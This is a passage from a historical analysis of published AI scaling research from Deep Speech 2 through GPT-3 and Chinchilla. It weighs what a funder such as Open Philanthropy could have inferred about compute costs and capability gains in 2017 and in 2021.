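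One could use Open Philanthropy's planning papers from 2016 to 2022 to test Karnofsky's argument, by checking which grants would have changed under a better forecast and whether anyone had examined the OpenAI partnership on the assumption that the lab would turn commercial. Testing Yudkowsky's argument would require evidence that the funder turned down or reshaped projects because its staff thought AI was decades away, and that grantees changed what they wrote to suit the funder. On the last point, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI recalled in the same discussion that an Open Philanthropy staff member once declined to share a belief for fear that grantees would adapt their views to match.

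## Published experiments on scaling before GPT-2

By March 2017 the technical literature already suggested why industry might pull ahead of academia in AI. Several of the best AI results of the previous five years had come from larger networks and more data, and training those networks took more computing power than most universities could afford. The evidence later grew stronger. Many of the papers that people now cite as early signs of scaling appeared after the OpenAI grant, one only weeks after, but all of them were available by January 2019, the month before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2.

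### What the literature supported in March 2017

Accounts of scaling usually begin with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. It had 60 million parameters, and its designers trained it in under a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), which were made for video games but also suit neural networks. They expected to improve its results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and later that year Google described a neural translation system it had trained on 96 GPUs. But all three systems also depended on new ideas, so their success doesn't show how much scale alone contributed.

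The best evidence on scale came from speech recognition. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese company Baidu trained a network on random samples of different sizes from about 12,000 hours of transcribed English speech. In an ordinary test, the network got 29.2% of words wrong when trained on 1% of the recordings, 13.8% when trained on 10%, and 8.5% when trained on all of them. The Baidu team described this as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in data cuts the error rate by about 40%, and concluded that more labelled speech would keep improving such systems. Enlarging one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters also cut its error rate from 10.6% to 7.8%.

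The power law fits these numbers only roughly, since the first tenfold increase in data cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%. The gains may have been starting to run out, or the network in this test, fixed at 68 million parameters, may have been too small to use all the data. A reader in early 2017 could not tell which explanation was right. The final system beat human transcribers on three of four sets of clearly read speech, but made almost twice as many errors as they did on recordings from noisy places such as buses and cafés.

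Open Philanthropy could hardly have been closer to this result, since the paper's first-named author was the funder's own adviser, Dario Amodei.

The evidence on language was more mixed. For *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google trained models to predict the next word in a collection of about a billion words. They measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 30 equally likely words. Their best single model lowered the record from 51.3 to 30.0 with a twentieth of the parameters of the previous record holder, so the gain came from better design rather than size. Among models of the same design, however, larger ones did better. Widening the network's main layer fourfold lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7. The researchers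 expected that modeling human language very well would require large models and therefore large amounts of data.

A patient reader could also have worked out how fast the use of computing was growing. Most papers gave the number of GPUs and the days of training, or enough detail to count the operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which first appeared in May 2018 as "AI and Compute", did this arithmetic. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Five of the systems it covers were public before the grant:

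| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 2012 | 0.005–0.006 | 1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 2014 | 0.09 | about 16 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2015 | 0.25–0.30 | about 50 |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 2016 | 22–31 | about 5,000 |
| Google's production translation system | 2016 | 79, a rough guess | about 14,000 |

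Leaving out the rough guess, the largest run grew about 5,000-fold in four years, or a little over eightfold a year. The architecture search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, which would cost about $540,000 at an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour. If runs kept growing eightfold a year while computing became a third cheaper each year, their cost would multiply by about 5.3 a year. After three years, when the OpenAI grant would run out, one experiment would cost about $80 million, more than twice the whole grant.

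Nobody seems to have published such a calculation before the grant, and there were good reasons to distrust one. It depends on picking out the systems that used the most compute, which is easier in hindsight, and the architecture search trained 12,800 small networks instead of one large one. A funder could reasonably have doubted that eightfold growth would last even two more years. But continued growth was possible, and it would affect whether a nonprofit could stay among the leading labs, which was central to Open Philanthropy's case for the grant.

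### The first months after the grant

In April 2017 OpenAI published a result that made predicting text look more promising as a route to general skills. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network trained to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was not told which reviews were favourable, but one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a text was positive or negative. This unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. Training took about a month, so the work was probably well under way, and perhaps finished, when Open Philanthropy announced its grant in March 2017. Insiders would therefore have known about it a few weeks before the public did.

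In a section of the same paper headed "Capacity Ceiling", the OpenAI researchers used their network to classify Yelp reviews. Accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as they increased the number of labelled examples ten-thousandfold, and a simple statistical method that counted short word sequences did slightly better. The researchers called the ceiling a "stumbling point" for scaling. However, they used the extra examples only to train a small classifier attached to the finished network, so the test did not show the effect of training the network itself on more text.

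In July 2017, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University published *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, for which they trained image networks on 300 million images. The standard dataset had stayed at about a million images for five years while computing power and network size grew. Performance on several tasks rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Larger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones, and performance had not levelled off at 300 million. An earlier study with 100 million images had found a plateau, which Sun and colleagues attributed partly to networks that were too small.

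The gains took a lot of compute, though. Two months of pretraining on the 300 million pictures, using 50 GPUs, raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%, so sceptics of scaling could cite the result as easily as enthusiasts could.

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in June 2017, and it later became the basis of nearly all large language models. Earlier language networks usually read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they couldn't process the hundredth word until they had processed the ninety-ninth. A Transformer updates its representation of each word with a weighted average of information from other words, and learns how to set the weights. During training it can do this for every word at once, so it can use many chips efficiently. This made the design very important for scaling, but few readers had reason to see that in 2017. OpenAI estimated that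 training the original Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a third as much as Deep Speech 2, and listed it among recent advances that had needed only modest compute.

### Baidu's learning curves

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which reported the first broad measurements of how error falls with scale. They used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition.

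The researchers began each time with one of the best existing network designs and a large dataset. They shuffled the data and cut it into samples that roughly doubled in size, starting in some cases from 0.1% of the dataset or less. For each sample, they trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate set of test examples. Choosing the best network size for each sample was an advance on the Deep Speech 2 experiment, which kept the network the same size as the data grew.

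When they plotted error against data with both axes on a logarithmic scale, much of each curve was close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

ε(*m*) ≈ α*m*^β

Here ε is the error, *m* is the number of training examples, α is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply it falls. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^β. The exponents differed greatly between tasks, and the last two columns below follow from them by arithmetic:

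| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times as much |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times as much |
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |

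(The rows use different measures of error, so the comparison between tasks is loose.)

For predicting words, ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.066, or about 0.86, which is a 14% cut. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 4.0, which means it typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 1.8%. With ten times the data, the loss falls to 3.44 and the probability rises to 3.2%. With a hundred times the data, the loss is 2.95 and the probability is 5.2%. Each further 14% cut needs ten times as much text as the one before.

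Larger datasets also need larger models. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the best model size for predicting words grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so ten times the data needs about five times the parameters. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the 14% reduction in loss takes about 49 times as much compute, and halving the loss takes some 50 million times as much. The researchers didn't publish these two figures, but they did point out that such curves could be used to project how much compute a given accuracy would require.

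The straight line, or power-law region, covers only the middle of the full curve. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and on ImageNet this lasted until it had about 25 pictures of each kind of object. The curve should eventually flatten as it approaches an error that no amount of data can remove, because some examples have wrong labels and some things are impossible to predict. The Baidu group saw this last region only in toy problems, so nobody knew how far the power-law region extended, which is the main thing a forecaster would have wanted to know.

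They also found that better network designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly the same exponent. If this held generally, a better design would give a lab a one-off gain, while continued progress would depend on data and compute.

The evidence had gaps. The samples for each task spanned only two or three factors of ten. Results for the largest models tended to fall above the line. Adjusting the training settings often fixed this, but some doubt remained about whether the law had failed or the models had been poorly tuned. The researchers also ran out of GPU memory on the largest datasets.

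The paper seems to have had little immediate influence on the debate about AI's future. In 2018 Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each wrote a careful essay about what more compute would bring without mentioning Baidu's curves. The paper's reputation grew later. In *Focus on the future learn from the past*, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Baidu, calls his team's work there a "precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws". Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published those laws in 2020, fitting similar formulas to language models over a much wider range.

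### What a lower error is worth

Baidu's formula predicts a model's average error, but not what the model will be able to do. A 14% lower loss could come from better spelling, better grammar, more facts or some ability to reason, and someone worried about powerful AI would care about some of these much more than others. A reader could have accepted every number in the paper and still believed that language models would never be more than a component of speech and translation software.

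In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on each of 12 language tasks. With few changes to its design, the model beat the best previous results on 9 of them. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short story, it beat the previous best result by 8.9 percentage points.

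OpenAI's accompanying announcement also reported that the model could begin to do some tasks without any training on them, and that its scores on these rose steadily as its predictions of text improved. This provided the missing evidence of a link between loss and ability, but it was weak evidence, because the scores were still low and a very simple method did better at answering questions. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model's understanding was brittle and that text is an incomplete guide to the world. But it had used only one machine with eight GPUs and about five gigabytes of text, and it saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. By mid-2018, anyone who read OpenAI's website could find a plan to scale up language models and a reason to think it might work.

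### Reasons to doubt that scale was the answer

The leading labs were not yet spending as if they believed this. OpenAI and DeepMind were both putting their largest efforts into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI was training programs to play the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, almost 2,000 times the 0.96 that GPT-1 took. Someone who judged the field by where its best-informed people put their money would have expected advanced AI to come from game-playing systems.

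Published experiments also documented failures of deep learning. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with the technique and argued that it might be approaching a wall. In one experiment he described, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers at Vicarious, the lab that Open Philanthropy had considered in 2017, found that a program that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when they raised or lowered the paddle slightly. Marcus also quoted François Chollet of Google, who thought that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017.

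Marcus traced many of these problems to one cause, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with an experiment on much smaller networks. He trained them to return whatever number they received, but showed them only even numbers, written in binary. They correctly returned even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on odd ones, answering 14 when given 15. The last binary digit of an even number is always zero, so training had never required the networks to produce a one there. Adding units or layers did not help. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between their examples but cannot reliably go beyond them.

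Baidu's results, published a month earlier, do not refute Marcus's argument. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their data before dividing it, so that small samples would resemble the full training set, and they tested on held-out examples of the same general kind. Marcus was concerned with situations that differ from the training data. A system's error could fall smoothly in Baidu's tests while the system remained easy to fool. Scaling could resolve his concern only if training data became broad enough to cover nearly all situations. He partly conceded this when he wrote that with infinite data and computing there might be little need for any other technique. In early 2018 it was reasonable to think that training data was unlikely to become that broad.

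Some of his claims were soon outdated. He thought deep learning had little to offer on problems of common sense, but five months later GPT-1 set records on two tests designed to measure common sense. By the end of 2018, this should have made a reader somewhat less confident that deep learning would hit a wall. Still, the failures he had listed remained, and GPT-1's creators acknowledged similar ones.

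### The argument over "AI and Compute"

"AI and Compute" attracted much more attention than Baidu's curves had. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording and credits it to Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 (OpenAI later corrected this to 3.4) and had grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every 18 months, as in Moore's law, it would have grown 12-fold. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) reported the analysis the day after it was published. In *On AI and Compute*, one reader recalled being astonished and at first taking the analysis as a sign that powerful AI was closer than people thought.

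The headline figure compares AlexNet, an image classifier, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go player, so it measures how much compute the most ambitious labs were willing to use and shows little about the resulting performance. OpenAI asserted that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many areas, but the data it presented were on the amount of compute used. It conceded that cost would eventually limit the trend. But it thought that the biggest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars and that companies could afford much more, so it warned against being confident that growth would stop soon.

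Carey estimated how long spending could sustain the trend. Compute per run was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, that cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government were willing to spend 1% of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project, the trend could continue for 5 to 6 years. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another 3 or 4 years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that the trend would continue for five more years on existing technology, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

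Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* drew a more pessimistic conclusion in December 2018. Garfinkel argued that the AI progress people had seen since 2012 had turned out to take far more compute than they had assumed, so each unit of compute must have achieved less than they thought. Compute had grown 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, while Moore's law would have predicted a 12-fold increase, or fewer than 4. Anyone who had assumed Moore's law should therefore credit each doubling with about a fifth as much progress. And if growth this fast would soon become unaffordable, progress should slow down. Garfinkel noted that people in most other sciences treat rapidly rising research costs as bad news.

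The argument was right about what the trend alone could prove, but it relied on general impressions of progress to judge the value of compute, when Baidu had measured part of that value directly. A power law implies that each doubling reduces the error by less than the one before. It was still unclear whether the later reductions would bring more valuable abilities than the earlier ones, and in January 2019 the published evidence on that was little more than GPT-1.

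For a funder thinking about OpenAI's future, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Carey and Garfinkel doubted that the trend would last long enough to produce extremely capable AI because the largest experiments were becoming so expensive. On Carey's figures, a single one would cost $1 billion by late 2020 or early 2021 if the trend continued. Costs rose more slowly than that because the trend slowed, as both had said it must. But even $100 million would have been more than three times Open Philanthropy's whole grant. From July 2018, anyone who read Carey's essay could see that a nonprofit lab aiming to stay at the frontier would probably need much richer backers or have to find a cheaper way to compete.

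## Published experiments on scaling from GPT-2 to 2021

At the start of 2019, the best public evidence that lowering a language model's loss gives it new abilities was GPT-1's low scores on tasks it had not been trained for. Over the next 27 months, OpenAI measured how language models improve with scale, then built one more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Anyone considering the Anthropic investment in May 2021 could read the results, and several of the company's founders had helped produce them.

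### GPT-2 and the bitter lesson

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, was essentially a larger GPT-1. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, whereas GPT-1 was trained on about five gigabytes of books. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do some translation, summarising and question answering without being trained on those tasks. To get a summary, a user could type "tl;dr" after an article and let the model continue. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model*, GPT-2 set records on seven of eight benchmarks without being trained on any of them.

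OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, attributes these abilities to "naturally occurring demonstrations" in the training text. A web page may give a French phrase and then its English meaning, so a model that predicts such pages well has to learn some translation. The results were still mostly poor. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

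OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing possible misuse, and released a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. Until then, outsiders had to judge the full model mainly by OpenAI's own samples and scores.

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that people often cite as the manifesto of scaling. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In his account, researchers tend to build in what they know because it helps within one project, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper and general methods overtake theirs.

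The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He objected that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, for example into the design of image-recognition networks, and that Moore's law was slowing down. Both essays argued from history and offered no new measurements. Sutton's was also a limited guide for funders because its optimism rested mainly on computing getting cheaper, which would let a patient lab with a fixed budget keep improving. The growth that OpenAI had documented in "AI and Compute" came mostly from higher spending, so a lab with a fixed budget would fall behind.

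### How Kaplan and colleagues measured scaling

Baidu's team had shown in 2017 that error falls predictably with more data. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They fitted a single formula to the combined effects of data and model size, for both images and language, and used small networks to predict the error of larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the most influential study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in January 2020. It added compute and covered a far wider range of scales.

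The OpenAI team trained Transformers on 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The text came to about 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at roughly 1.4 tokens per word. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- They varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, a range of six orders of magnitude. (They left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, because this gave cleaner trends.)
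- They cut the dataset down in steps, to as little as 22 million tokens.
- They compared training runs across eight orders of magnitude of compute.
- They changed the network's shape while keeping its size fixed. This made little difference: a network of 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48 narrower ones.

Three formulas summarise the results. *L* is the loss per token, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days:

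*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

Each formula holds only when the other quantities are not holding the model back. A huge network trained on little text soon stops improving, for example. The third also assumes that the lab divides its compute in the best way between a larger model and more training. The exponents determine how much each increase buys:

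| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss with 10 times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, which is the 11% reduction. With one petaflop/s-day, about what GPT-1 took, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 7%. With ten petaflop/s-days, the loss falls to 2.37 and the probability rises to 9%. With 1,000, the loss is 1.88 and the probability is 15%.

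Kaplan and colleagues also advised labs on how to use more compute, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the data needed as compute to the power 0.27. A lab with ten times the compute should therefore make its model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Larger models learned more from each example, so it was more efficient to train a very large model and end training well before it stopped improving.

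"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that its formulas could not hold forever. If data grows as slowly with compute as the paper advised, the lowest loss the data allows falls by about 7% for every tenfold increase in compute, while the compute formula predicts a fall of 11%. Eventually the predicted loss would be lower than the data allowed. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but warned that these figures could be ten times lower or higher. It suggested that the formulas might break down by then, or that the models might have learned nearly everything that text can reliably teach.

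Open Philanthropy probably knew about this work early. Ajeya Cotra, who was working on its forecast of transformative AI, took part in discussions and gave feedback on drafts, according to the acknowledgements.

### Why a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

Ten times the compute reduced loss by only 11%, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that returns were diminishing. But loss is an average over every token, so a small reduction can include a large gain in a skill that affects only a few tokens and matters a great deal to users.

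As an invented example, suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by adding numbers, and that a model which learns to add raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each of them falls by ln(90), or about 4.5, so its average loss falls by 0.0045. If the average was 1.76, this is a fall of about 0.25%. An 11% fall could come from about 40 new skills of this kind, or equally well from slightly better guesses everywhere and no new skills.

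Like Baidu's formulas, the new ones could not predict which capabilities a larger model would gain. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the smooth curve "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as smooth economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Somebody had to pay to train the larger model to find out what those changes were.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in May. The model had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft provided the computing cluster and later took an exclusive licence to the model. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, to show the effect of size.

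GPT-3's loss was almost exactly what the earlier work had suggested. Training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula published in January gives a loss of 1.76. The curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. Brown and colleagues judged that the power law had continued for another two orders of magnitude with at most a slight deviation. Many of the same people worked on both papers, so this was hardly an independent test, but the formula was published before the result.

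The new ability was few-shot learning. A user gives the model some solved examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests. Most of the earlier systems in the table had been trained specifically for the test.

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
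|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 91.8 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual knowledge) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

When given examples, GPT-3 beat the best earlier system on two of these tests and lost on three, but it scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, up from GPT-2's 4%. On LAMBADA, other researchers had recently noticed that doubling the size of a model had raised the record by only 1.5 points, and had argued that more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record by 18 points, partly because the test was presented as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. This format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, so a researcher who tested only small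 models would have rejected it.

A programming error left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training text, and retraining the model was too expensive. OpenAI estimated that the overlap had little effect on most scores, and it marked or withheld any doubtful ones.

### Gwern and nostalgebraist

Informed readers disagreed sharply about what GPT-3 meant. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, made the most ambitious case for its importance. The essay's hypothesis is that intelligence needs no secret ingredient, and that simple networks become more intelligent as they grow, if they have enough varied data and compute. Gwern argues that a model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words appear together, and that each step lowers the loss a lot. What remains to be learned is rare and difficult, such as remembering over several pages that a character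 has died. Mistakes of this kind add very little to the average loss, so the last small improvements require the most understanding.

Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, and thought that models with trillions of parameters were feasible for $10 million to $100 million. Gwern also connected this to OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI was betting on scale without an endowment or an owner like Google, so it had needed a for-profit arm to raise money. (Gwern has edited the essay since 2020, so its present wording is not always good evidence of what it said then.)

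In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and written a good deal about it, took the opposing view and described the new model as "just a bigger GPT-2". The blogger argued that GPT-3 only confirmed the power of large Transformers, which GPT-2 had revealed when few people knew of it. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, one example helped but further ones added little, which is odd if the model is really learning from them. The arithmetic tests supplied 50 solved problems, more than someone who can add would need to recognize the task. The blogger was more impressed by an experiment that OpenAI covered only briefly, in which GPT-3 used invented words correctly in sentences all six times.

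In the comments, nostalgebraist and a commenter called dxu disagreed about how to read the graphs. On many tasks, nostalgebraist saw that the gains from size had nearly stopped, well below the level of models trained specially for them. dxu pointed to other tasks, including arithmetic, on which models up to several billion parameters made little progress and larger ones improved quickly. If abilities arrive in jumps, a flat line does not show that a model has reached its limit. nostalgebraist replied that most of the jumps looked like noise. The published data could not settle this, because there were only eight models and often only one was large enough to show a jump. But another reader soon closed half of the gap on one of the supposedly flat tasks just by rewording the prompt, so some of the low scores reflected OpenAI's prompts more than GPT-3's limits.

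Gwern was right about the main question, since larger models kept improving and gained abilities that GPT-3 lacked. But Gwern underestimated the competition, doubting that many organisations would change course and arguing that Google's labs lacked the conviction to follow. Two years later, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* listed large models from DeepMind, Google and Facebook. The original essay also mixes units when it says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss. Its figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 uses base-2 logarithms, while GPT-3's 1.73 uses natural ones. In the same units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by only a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, because a smaller fall in loss had produced the new abilities.

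The blogger was right that examples in a prompt are a poor way to draw out what a model knows, and ChatGPT later depended on further training with human feedback. A later review of the post repeats most of its criticisms but withdraws the claims that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable and that obviously nobody would use prompting in practice. Soon after the post appeared, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 for customers to use through prompting. In another essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, the blogger forecast that bigger models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". This forecast proved wrong, though the models that disproved it differed from GPT-3 in more than size.

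Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear when they did. Gwern calculated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of about 1.24, but when it came to what the model would learn, wrote, "I don't know." In 2022 Gwern recalled that within half a year of the GPT-3 paper, researchers were saying they had expected the result all along. Gwern is partisan, but this recollection fits Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight.

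### Other kinds of data

In October 2020 another OpenAI team tested whether the pattern was peculiar to language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained similar Transformers on images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematical problems. The loss followed a power law in every case, but they had to add a constant:

*L* = *L*∞ + (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

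Here *x* is model size or compute, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large *x* became, because some of the data is unpredictable. Ten times the compute cut the rest of the loss by 32% for mathematics and 21% for images 32 pixels wide, but only about 11% for language. Even with GPT-3's results, the researchers could not estimate *L*∞ for language, so there was no sign yet of where the language curve would flatten.

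At the start of 2019, it was still unclear whether later reductions in loss were more valuable than earlier ones. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and briefly retrained them to recognise objects. Performance at recognising objects kept improving with model size, even after the loss at generating images had almost stopped falling. This is consistent with Gwern's claim that the last reductions in loss are valuable, though recognising objects is very different from reasoning.

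The other finding gives some support to Gary Marcus's argument that neural networks cannot reliably go beyond their training examples. When the team tested its models on mathematical problems harder than those in training, larger models did better, but only to the extent that they also did better on the ordinary problems. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported familiar weaknesses in GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one test, it wrote that a lawyer should wear a bathing suit to court because the bathing suit was clean. In another, which GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tried it earlier, it lost track of clothes left at a dry cleaner's.

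### What a reader had in May 2021 and not in March 2017

In March 2017 the best public measurement of scaling was one curve for speech recognition over a hundredfold range of data, and readers had to work out for themselves how quickly compute was growing. By March 2021 they had formulas for how language models scaled over eight orders of magnitude of compute, a test of those formulas over two more orders of magnitude, similar results for several other kinds of data, and a product that developers could try. The largest published training run had grown from at most about 80 petaflop/s-days to 3,640.

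The evidence had also reached people outside the small group who read scaling papers. In March, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely read survey from Stanford, reported that few-shot learning was mostly absent in GPT-2 and had appeared with the increase in scale. A month earlier, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarised a workshop at which several participants expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. One compared such models to particle accelerators, because both need many people with different skills to build and run them. This suggested that a lab that scaled up would need far more engineers and infrastructure staff than research groups had usually had.

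In 2017 it was reasonable to treat steady gains from scale as one possibility among several, but by 2021 the sensible default was to expect gains from at least the next tenfold increase. Few people wrote down probabilities. One commenter on the "disappointing" post wrote that GPT-3 had raised their confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up, and from 20% to 30% that some sort of transformative AI would arrive within five years. It was reasonable to raise the first estimate more than the second, because a lower loss was now much easier to predict than its consequences.

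The cost was also easier to predict. At Gwern's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3, a run with a hundred times the compute would cost $500 million at 2020 prices. If Anthropic had spent its entire first round of $124 million on one training run, it could have bought about 25 times GPT-3's compute, which the formula predicted would lower the loss by 15%. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann, who had all helped to write the OpenAI papers, so an investor could ask them how much more money their plan would need.

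### The correction of 2022, and scaling since

Part of the best public evidence was wrong. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Baidu's results had pointed to a third answer, as the second and third columns show for a lab with ten times the compute:

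| Results | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

(The first row assumes that compute is proportional to size times data. Baidu also used older network designs and was not looking for the cheapest way to reach a given loss, so the comparison is rough.)

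Hoffmann's group tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less text with about the same compute. The resulting rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter, which implies that OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's compute on a model of roughly 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of Kaplan's error to the small scale of the original experiments and to leaving out the vocabulary parameters, which matter most in small models.

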